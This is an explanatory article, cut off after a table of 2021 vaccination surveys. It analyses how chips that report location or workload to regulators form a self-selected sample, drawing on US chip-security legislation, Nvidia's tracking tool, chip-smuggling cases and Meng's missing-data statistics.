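# Selection effects in telemetry from governed AI chips

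## What governed chips report, and which chips do not report

A governed AI chip is a processor with a feature that reports its location, licence status or workload to someone other than its owner, or that enforces a rule on its use. US lawmakers want such features mainly to catch smuggling. Some researchers hope they could also help verify an AI treaty by showing whether anyone is secretly training a powerful system. In both cases, the reports come only from chips with a working feature and don't cover the rest of the world's hardware.

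Suppose a regulator requires developers to declare every large training run. Over a year, nine million chips report, and all of them were doing ordinary work, such as answering customers' questions or ranking videos. Another million chips do not report. A developer who wants to hide a training run has a reason to put it on those chips, so the regulator cannot assume that they were doing ordinary work too. If chance alone decided which chips report, nine million would be a large enough sample to make that assumption safe. But whether a chip reports depends on what its users do with it. This is a selection effect, and adding more reporting chips that do ordinary work does not remove the error it causes.

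AI chips are processors that perform many simple arithmetic operations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games, and the leading designer is the American company Nvidia. A cluster is a group of chips connected by fast network links so that they can share one computation. In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model for weeks or months and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Large runs can use tens of thousands of chips or more. The largest clusters, which train or run the most capable models, are called frontier clusters.

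Chips differ in power, so analysts often count capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. A chip half as powerful counts as one half. Coverage, written f, is the share of all AI computing capacity that sits on governed chips and reports. If the ten million chips in the example are identical, f is 0.9, and the remaining tenth is ungoverned hardware. A risky workload is a computation that the rule is meant to find. In the example, that is an undeclared training run, while under an export control it may be any use at all in a forbidden country. Displacement occurs when a developer responds to a rule by moving a risky workload to ungoverned hardware instead of giving it up.

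### Location, licence status and workload

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a chip or server sends while it runs. The usual proposal for locating a chip is to time a signal. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and measures how long it takes to receive a reply signed with the chip's secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several landmarks narrows the area. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows.

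The method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but often too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it does not show what the chip computes. The company that runs the landmarks would receive the result first. An export-control agency would learn of it when a check failed or when the agency asked.

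A report on licence status would show whether a particular chip currently has permission to run. Export licences today are paperwork, and nothing inside a chip checks them after it arrives. Under rules the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026, companies need an export licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, proposed a plan to stop unlicensed chips from booting (Tech.co, *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*). He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which would require operators to have a licence to run advanced GPUs and chips to pass a check before connecting (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*,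 2026). The licensing agency, or a chip designer acting for it, could then learn which chips are active and who holds the licences, but it would learn what work the chips do only if the licence set conditions on that work.

Workload reports would reveal more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that favours location checks, points out that chips already report their temperature and power consumption. From these readings, together with memory use and the traffic between chips, an analyst can try to infer whether a cluster is training a large model or serving users. At present, the main users of these readings are data centre operators, who use them to find overheating or idle machines. A regulator or treaty inspectorate would need a new arrangement to get them, and operators have commercial reasons to resist one, because the readings can reveal details of a customer's business.

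### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act of May 2025 is the bill that comes closest to making any such report compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill would direct the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, to require exporters to add security mechanisms to the supply chain for advanced AI chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the extra work would take the bureau ten full-time employees, which suggests a fairly modest operation.

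In June 2026 Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the act as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. Its definition of a chip security mechanism includes three ways of checking where a chip is:

- An auditor visits the buyer's approved site from time to time and inspects or counts the chips.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another body that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable periodically attests that all the chips are accounted for.
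- A landmark server times a signal to the chip, in the manner described above.

The Secretary may require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. A chip could therefore satisfy the act without sending any signal, if an auditor has counted it or a company has vouched for it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, Rehman (2026) sensibly objects that the act calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. An owner who expects the auditors can move incriminating hardware before they come.

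All three methods start from a list of lawfully exported chips. If a chip on the list stops reporting, an official can ask where it went, and the purpose of the check is to find missing chips. Selection therefore does less harm to location data, at least for chips on the list, than to workload data. A chip that has stopped reporting may be broken, stolen or busy with a secret training run, and the missing reports don't show which. The checks are also better at testing whether what an owner declared is true (correctness) than whether the owner declared everything that belonged in the declaration (completeness).

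How much of this a regulator would learn depends on the bill's wording, which has already changed. The March text, which Rehman quotes, requires Commerce to write a rule under which it learns of every failed check and any evidence of tampering. In Huizenga's version, the rule "may include" a duty to report these. Both versions give Commerce a year after enactment to issue the final rule.

The Chip Security Act's prospects improved over the second half of 2026. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the main package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, would include the act along with two other chip bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures, according to a Politico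 report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. On 4 December Congress had not yet released the agreed text, so the act was close to passage but not yet law.

### Whether the checks can work, and what Nvidia has built

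The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who co-sponsors the act, said in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised by Newsroom America, that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions with him was "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

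Foster's recollection is thin evidence on its own, but other evidence supports it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* recounts how a small team of software engineers located an H100 by timed signals, using off-the-shelf software and a few weeks' work. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, though those reports stay with the owner and so do not make the chips governed. It seems safe to say that someone can build a location check. The industry's stronger point is about scale, because trade groups want the technology validated across a worldwide deployment first. Neither example settles that point or shows how well a check works against an owner who is trying to defeat it.

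Nvidia announced its own program, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install it on their servers. It reads the GPUs' telemetry and times their servers' communication with Nvidia's servers, which gives a location about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, because Blackwell chips are better at proving to a distant computer that nobody has altered their hardware or software.

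On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia aims to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date. Martin reports that Nvidia will also keep checking some customers' sites in person after delivery.

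The tool now monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small part of the millions in use. These chips are already a selected sample, though a harmless one, because until the requirement takes effect they belong to customers who saw some benefit in installing the tool. A smuggler would see no benefit. The requirement will add companies that would not have volunteered, but only those that Nvidia knows as customers. The data go to the customer and to Nvidia. Faisal writes that US officials could use them in audits, but an audit is very different from a continuous feed to a regulator.

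### The hardware outside

Ungoverned hardware comes from several sources, and the text of the Chip Security Act shows how a mandate can leave each of them open.

- Chips sold before a mandate. Huizenga's version attaches its requirement to the moment when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that is already abroad and stays where it is does not trigger it. The H100 experiment suggests that software could bring many older chips in later, but somebody with access to the machine has to install it.
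- Chips from makers outside the mandate, such as the Chinese company Huawei. An American export rule does not reach a chip that China designs, makes and uses. The bill even allows Commerce to waive its requirements, subject to several conditions, if enough foreign chips escape them to put American companies at a disadvantage. A waiver of that kind would lower coverage further.
- Smuggled chips. These may contain every reporting feature that the law demands and still send nothing useful, because their holders keep them away from the landmark servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.
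- Consumer graphics cards. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to cover chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. Gaming cards lack the fast links of a data-centre cluster, which makes them a poor choice for a very large training run but a usable one for smaller jobs.
- Chips whose owners have switched reporting off. An owner can block the network connection, tamper with the chip or feed it false signals. With a program that the customer installs, the owner may simply remove it.

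Chips inside the United States, where many of the largest clusters are, would also be ungoverned by design, because nothing in Huizenga's version directs Commerce to apply the requirements to them. Their owners are not evading the rules, and neither is a university with old GPUs or a Chinese company that distrusts American reporting features after its own government summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors". The size of the selection effect therefore depends on how many owners of ungoverned chips are hiding something and how many are not.

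No American regulator yet receives workload telemetry from chips under a mandate. The Chip Security Act would not change this, since it covers whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination and lets Commerce record each exported chip's location and user, but does not mention what the chip computes. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of a draft of the bill from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the bill as putting off telemetry until after a feasibility study. Another government could be collecting workload data without announcing it. But there are no public mandatory workload reports in which anyone could have measured the selection effect, so for now it is a prediction. The prediction is based on reasoning about what a person with a hidden project would do, and on evidence from older reporting systems, such as those for fishing and tax.

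## How risky workloads come to run on chips that do not report

Someone who plans a forbidden computation can run it on governed chips, run it on ungoverned hardware or give it up. Ungoverned hardware usually costs more, so the choice of chip depends on whether escaping the monitor is worth the extra money. A user moves to ungoverned hardware when

Δp × L + m > c

Here Δp is the added chance of detection on governed chips compared with ungoverned ones. L is what the user loses if the regulator finds out, including fines, seized machines and cancelled contracts. The burden of being monitored, m, includes staff time and the risk that readings reveal business details, and innocent users bear it too. The extra cost of ungoverned hardware is c.

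If ungoverned chips cost 50% more than governed ones, a firm with a $50 million hardware budget would pay an extra $25 million to switch to them. A firm that follows the rules has no violation to detect, so Δp × L, the increase in its chance of detection on governed chips times its loss if caught, is close to zero. It stays on governed chips even if monitoring costs it $500,000. Now suppose a rule-breaker has the same budget, is 0.5 more likely to be detected on governed chips, and would lose $200 million if caught. Staying would add $100 million to its expected losses, four times the extra cost of switching, so it moves to ungoverned chips.

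These numbers are invented, but two of them have some support. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from a Washington think tank, estimates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of over $200 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI computing, puts resale prices for smuggled chips at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At twice the manufacturer's price, the extra cost is $50 million, and the rule-breaker still saves money by moving. Staying would be cheaper only if the premium exceeded 200%.

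The added chance of detection, Δp, is much harder to estimate. CNAS notes that smuggling American technology into China has rarely led to any penalty. If Δp were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected loss would be $20 million and the rule-breaker would stay on governed chips, where a weak monitor would probably miss the violation. A better detector on governed chips therefore gives rule-breakers more reason to use other chips.

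The premium also needs careful interpretation because it comes from a black market whose buyers mostly cannot get the best chips lawfully, so they are paying for access rather than privacy. It also varies a lot between deals. Among the cases Epoch AI lists, one reseller sold servers with a manufacturer's price of about $180 million for $230 million, while another roughly doubled a price of $50 million. Renting may carry no premium. CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* article whose headline was that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. However, c includes more than the price. Huawei's chips have less mature software, and CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

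The inequality also leaves out the owner's option to drop the project. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.75 on governed chips and 0.25 on ungoverned ones. The lower figure is Epoch AI's median guess for the share of diverted computing capacity that ever comes to light, which it based partly on tax evasion. Running the project on ungoverned hardware then costs $25 million in premium and $50 million in expected losses. An owner will move the project there if it is worth more than $75 million to them after its ordinary costs, and will drop it if it is worth less. In both cases the governed chips report no undeclared training run, so the regulator cannot tell from this telemetry whether the rule deterred the project or displaced it.

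### Choosing at purchase

The simplest way for a user to stay out of the governed sample is to buy older, foreign or smuggled chips, or to keep using chips they already have. Buying smuggled chips takes little secrecy inside China because, as Epoch AI points out, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for such chips. Among sellers of complete servers who gave their stock, the average was around 1,200 GPUs, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

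Some of the buyers are ordinary institutions. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, analysed procurement records and found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are far too few for a large training run, but the purchases still count as violations under an export control.

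A buyer of new, lawful chips may also be able to choose whether the chips report. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, so a provider can stay out of the programme by forgoing partner status. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators in December that some customers or countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence, the company's location tool, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

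Reporting can even benefit an honest firm. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, complained to Martin that vetted customers in Malaysia now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he also said his company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval for GPUs. In the inequality, m is negative for such a customer, because monitoring lets it buy chips it otherwise could not.

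### Diversion after sale

A chip can also drop out of view when a lawful buyer passes it on to someone else. CNAS's model of smuggling has two main channels. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on. C4ADS traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Two much larger cases became public in 2025 and 2026.

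Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI chips from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. A Chinese gaming group spun it off in 2023, and it soon became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia had checked Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. About 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, were missing from Nvidia's catalogue.

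What happened to them is in dispute. Megaspeed denied any wrongdoing, and Bloomberg itself reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Nvidia said that its visits had "confirmed the GPUs are where they are supposed to be", in a statement that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). But Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays later Bloomberg findings that make the statement harder to accept:

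- Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but not how many chips it found there.
- Of eight data centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited, two said they had no Megaspeed hardware.
- A count that Nvidia gave US officials of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low.
- Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales to the company.

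In November 2026 a joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but announced no charges. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still looking into it. Journalists found the gap between imports and catalogue, but it is only suspected that the chips reached China. Some could be in a warehouse, where a monitor would also have missed them, but chips in storage cannot be running a hidden workload.

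The other case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker, and has gone further in court. Fortune (2026) reported that federal agents arrested its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, in March 2026. The indictment charges him and two others with a scheme to divert "massive quantities" of AI servers to China, according to a prosecutor quoted by the Department of Justice. By Epoch AI's reading, a pass-through company received servers worth $2.5 billion, holding roughly 80,000 chips, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of them in China.

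One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against Liaw are still allegations. He denies them, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and Supermicro says that the indictment names neither the company nor its chief executive.

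Telemetry played no part in the public account of either case. Each buyer stood out because records showed it had ordered more hardware than it seemed to have room for. If all of Megaspeed's chips had been sending location reports, investigators could have had a list of serial numbers to trace instead of a disputed total. But a regulator looking for undeclared training runs would still not know what the missing chips computed, and a diverted chip may well be used only to answer customers' questions.

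### Mixed fleets and missing reports

A company that owns both kinds of chip can move a risky job to the ones that do not report without buying or shipping anything. Its fleet might have 20,000 chips that report and 5,000 older ones that do not, and a person or, more likely, a scheduling program decides each day which jobs run where. Moving a job to the older chips might add $300,000 in electricity and delay. Even a 1-in-100 added chance of detection would justify that expense if detection would cost the company $50 million, because the expected loss is $500,000. Every report from the 20,000 chips is still true, and an auditor who counts the hardware finds nothing missing.

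For a company that already owns enough non-reporting chips for a risky workload, using them is probably the cheapest way to run it unreported. There is no public case of this, and there could hardly be one while no regulator collects workload reports. Tracking every chip works against smuggling, but it does not help if the company may lawfully own chips that never report their workloads.

Stopping a listed chip's reports is riskier for the user than using an unlisted chip, because the regulator knows that the listed chip exists and when it went quiet. How much this helps the regulator depends on how often chips go quiet for innocent reasons. Suppose faults and maintenance silence 1% of 100,000 governed chips on a normal day. A hidden job on 50 chips would go unnoticed among those 1,000. A run that needed 20,000 linked chips for two months would stand out, because the chips would fall silent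 together, on one network, and stay silent, whereas faults are scattered across many sites and end when a technician replaces a part. For large jobs, then, switching off the reports does little to reduce the chance of detection, and a careful rule-breaker would prefer chips that the regulator had never listed.

### Accurate reports, hidden customers

A chip can stay in the governed sample and report accurately while the regulator is still wrong about who is using it. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud to deploy 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes the plan as a way for ByteDance to work around controls on direct sales to China. A location check would correctly place the chips in Malaysia, and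 the owner on file would be a Southeast Asian cloud company, but the user would be ByteDance.

These rentals may have been legal at the time. Epoch AI notes that American controls generally permitted Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, and Megaspeed openly counted Alibaba among its clients. Since 19 November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, a company has needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to firms in countries barred from buying them. To apply that rule, officials have to know who is behind each rental account, which a chip cannot measure. When a senator pressed Huang on this, Huang said that the renters were not his customers and that "knowing your end users is a real problem for the world, for us".

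Renting chips under another name can lower the chance of detection in the inequality without adding the cost of ungoverned hardware. It also puts the risky workload in the data under a harmless label, whereas the other routes leave it out of the data. Checking customers' identities, as banks do, would address this better than having more chips report.

### How far the comparison with lemons goes

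Economists call a related problem adverse selection. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explained it with used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are sound and worth $10,000, half are faulty and worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so only faulty cars remain, and once buyers realise this they offer $4,000. With many grades of car, the best leave the market, the price drops, the next best leave, and the market can shrink to almost nothing.

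As in Akerlof's used-car market, one side has information the other lacks: users of governed chips know what they are running, the regulator does not, and users have some say in whether they take part. But in Akerlof's market the good cars leave, whereas here the risky workloads leave, so the governed sample looks healthier as they go. There is also no spiral, because Akerlof's spiral needs a price that falls as good sellers withdraw, and a regulator pays no such price for telemetry. When a rule-breaker leaves, the remaining users are no worse off and have no reason to follow. The monitor can therefore lose information while chips that report and chips that do not both continue to sell.

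A regulator might hope for a spiral in the opposite direction, but that would require harmless users to have no reasons of their own to avoid reporting. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if sellers can easily prove the quality of their goods, the best ones do so, buyers then think worse of those who stay silent, and eventually almost every seller has a reason to disclose. Similarly, if every harmless user chose governed chips, owning any other kind would look suspicious. Rudometkin's readiness to promise Fleet Intelligence in return for approval is a small step in that direction.

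### Harmless users outside, risky users inside

Many harmless users have such reasons. A drug company may fear that a rival could learn from its chips' power readings when it is training a new model. If it puts that risk at $30 million, m alone exceeds the $25 million premium in the earlier example, and the company buys ungoverned hardware even though it does not plan to break any rules.

Governments can impose the same choice on a whole country. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The American government restricted its sale there in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. In August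 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. China later restricted imports of the chip.

The H20 had no known reporting feature, so the Chinese government was reacting to a mere suspicion that the chip was governed. Security was probably not its only motive, since China also wants its companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers. The companies seem to have been much less worried. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the American ban, by Epoch AI's count. After President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly sought a combined 400,000 of them, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). If Beijing did keep chips with reporting features out of the country, a large amount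 of ordinary Chinese computing would be missing from the telemetry, along with any secret work.

Some risky users stay on governed chips. A few need a larger cluster of connected chips than they could find elsewhere. Others have never heard of the rule or misjudge whether it applies to them. For example, a developer who keeps training an existing model may pass a reporting threshold because no one added up the total compute. The inequality depends on the loss that users expect, which is zero for people who don't think they are doing anything wrong.

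Suppose there are 10,000 harmless workloads and 100 risky ones. If 1,000 of the harmless ones run on ungoverned hardware because of cost, privacy or national policy, and 80 of the risky ones move there to hide, then about 7% of the workloads on ungoverned hardware are risky, compared with 0.2% on governed chips. An inspector with time for only a few visits should start with the ungoverned hardware, but should not treat all of its owners as suspects, because about 93% of the workloads there are harmless.

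How strongly users sort themselves between governed and ungoverned chips depends on the size of the job. Under a rule against large undeclared training runs, someone with a $1 million project has little to fear from the monitor and would have to pay a 50% premium, or $500,000, to avoid it, so staying on governed chips is usually cheaper. The $50 million rule-breaker has much more reason to leave and can find a seller. CNAS describes one smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip with the servers included. At that price, the rule-breaker's budget and premium, $75 million in total, would buy 1,500 chips, well below the size of that order. For a project a hundred times larger, there may be no ungoverned cluster big enough for sale at any price. Sorting under such a rule is therefore likely to be strongest for mid-sized projects, which are large enough to attract a regulator's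 attention but small enough to run on hardware that smugglers and resellers can supply.

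## How far a large but selective dataset can mislead

Suppose the world has 20 million identical AI chips and 18 million of them report, so coverage f is 0.9. The rule again requires developers to declare large training runs, and a chip counts as risky while it is working on an undeclared one. Of the 20,000 risky chips, 16,000 (80%) do not report, because people with something to hide have more reason to pay for ungoverned hardware. Suppose also, generously, that the regulator recognises every risky chip that does report.

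In this hypothetical example, the regulator divides 4,000 risky chips by 18 million governed chips and finds that 0.022% of governed chips are risky. The true figure for all chips is 20,000 out of 20 million, or 0.1%, which is 4.5 times as high. The same arithmetic applies to any dataset with gaps.

### Three ways for reports to be missing

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases, which Carpenter and Smuk define in *Missing data* by what the chance that a value is missing depends on.

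Data are missing completely at random when the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself or on anything else in the analysis. For example, a faulty batch of network cards might stop one chip in ten from reporting, whatever the chips were doing. The regulator would lose data on about 2,000 of the 20,000 risky chips and about a tenth of the harmless ones, so the share of risky chips among those still reporting would stay very close to 0.1%.

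Data are called, confusingly, "missing at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on traits the analyst knows for every chip, but not on the value itself once those traits are held fixed. Suppose half of the 20 million chips were sold before a reporting mandate and half after it, and sales records show which are which. Suppose also that 82% of the older chips and 98% of the newer ones report, and that 0.04% of the older chips and 0.16% of the newer ones are risky. The raw share of risky chips among those reporting is then 0.105%, slightly above the true 0.1%, because newer chips are overrepresented. The regulator can correct this by calculating the rate for each group and averaging the two, as long as the chips that report in each group resemble those that don't.

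Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after the analyst accounts for every known trait. Displacement fits this definition. When a company with a mixed fleet puts an undeclared training run on a chip that does not report, instead of on a reporting chip of the same model, age and location, whether the regulator sees the work depends on what the work is. In the example, about 90% of harmless chips report and only 20% of risky ones do. Some owners are more inclined to break rules, so knowing who owns each chip would explain part of that difference, but not the part that comes from one owner choosing a chip for each job.

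The 16,000 risky chips are less than 1% of the 2 million that do not report, but they make the regulator's estimate too low by a factor of 4.5.

The regulator also cannot tell from the reports which case applies. Carpenter and Smuk explain that data alone can never definitively separate "missing at random" from "missing not at random". If the 2 million silent chips had the same rate of risky work as the others, about 444 of them would be risky, whereas in the example 16,000 are. In both cases, the telemetry would show the same 4,000 risky chips out of 18 million.

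Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that authors use the phrase in two senses. Rubin's original definition concerns only the gaps in the dataset an analyst has, while many later authors mean every pattern of gaps that could have arisen. A regulator who plans to collect telemetry for years needs the broader sense, because even if every risky chip happens to report one month, some may not report the next.

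### Where the error comes from

For each chip, R is 1 if the chip reports and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is 1 if the chip is risky and 0 if it isn't. Over all 20 million chips, the average of R is the coverage, f, and the average of Y is the true risky share, 0.001. R × Y is 1 only for the 4,000 risky chips that report, so its average is 4,000 divided by 20 million, or 0.0002.

The governed average is the number of risky reporting chips divided by the number of reporting chips, which is the average of R × Y divided by f. Subtracting the true average gives the error:

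governed average − true average = [average of (R × Y) − f × average of Y] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance between reporting (R) and riskiness (Y), so the error is that covariance divided by coverage. The covariance is zero if risky chips report as often as other chips, and negative if they report less often. In this example it is 0.0002 − 0.9 × 0.001 = −0.0007. Dividing by 0.9 gives −0.00078, or −0.078 percentage points, which is the gap between 0.022% and 0.1%.

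Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote this error as a product of three factors. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). After division by f, what remains is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between R and Y, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation and treats it as a measure of data quality. The middle factor measures data quantity and falls to zero when every chip reports. The last, σ, measures how much chips differ from one another. For a yes-or-no trait with a true share p, it is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.0316 in the example. The correlation is about −0.074, and −0.074 × 0.333 × 0.0316 again comes to −0.00078.

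The correlation of −0.074 in this example is more than three-quarters of the way to the worst case, though researchers in many fields would dismiss it as negligible. When a trait is this rare, the correlation cannot be much stronger. Even if every risky chip went silent, almost all silent chips would still be harmless, and by Meng's formula for the limits the correlation would reach only −0.095.

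Meng's equation is exact and makes no assumption about why chips fail to report. But it requires the recorded values to be correct, and they may be wrong when a company rents governed chips under another name. If such rentals disguised half of the 4,000 risky chips that report, the regulator would see a risky share of 0.011%, and the error would come from both missing and false records.

Every chip in the telemetry has R equal to 1, so the telemetry contains no direct information about how R and Y vary together. An analyst can calculate ρ only after learning the true answer from another source. Pollsters eventually get an election result, but a chip regulator has no comparable count of undeclared training runs.

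### What 18 million reports are worth

A random sample of n chips from a large population has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to the telemetry's error and solving for n gives what Meng calls the effective sample size, approximately

effective sample size = [f/(1 − f)] / ρ²

In the example, that is 9 divided by 0.00545, or about 1,650. Data from 18 million self-selected chips therefore give about as accurate an estimate of the share of risky chips as data from 1,650 chips that an inspector picks at random from the world's stock.

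An analyst who treated the 18 million chips as a random sample would not notice the bias. The usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.0215% to 0.0229%, while the true share is 0.1%. As Meng warns, more data would make the analyst surer of the wrong answer. With ten times as many chips in the same proportions, the interval would be about a third as wide but centred on the same value, and the effective sample size would still be 1,650.

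His own main example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and telling a pollster so. With opinions from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, a correlation of that size cuts the effective sample to about 400. The correlation in the chip example is almost 15 times as strong, but the effective sample is larger because coverage is 90% instead of 1%.

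High coverage does help. Meng compared a dataset covering 80% of a population with a 1% random survey that only 60% of people answer. The large dataset is more accurate until the correlation between being included and the quantity measured is about 26 times as large as in the survey.

The effective sample size also understates how useful telemetry is for enforcement. A random sample of 1,650 chips would contain fewer than two risky ones on average, and about one such sample in five would contain none, whereas the telemetry identifies 4,000. An agency that wants cases to investigate would much rather have the telemetry, even though the random sample is just as good for estimating how common risky chips are.

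### Surveys of vaccination in 2021

Vaccination surveys provide a test of Meng's equation because the true vaccination rate became known. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, *Nature*, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

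| Survey | How it found people | Typical size | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to a random sample of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | A panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for members who had none | 1,000 a wave | 4 percentage points |

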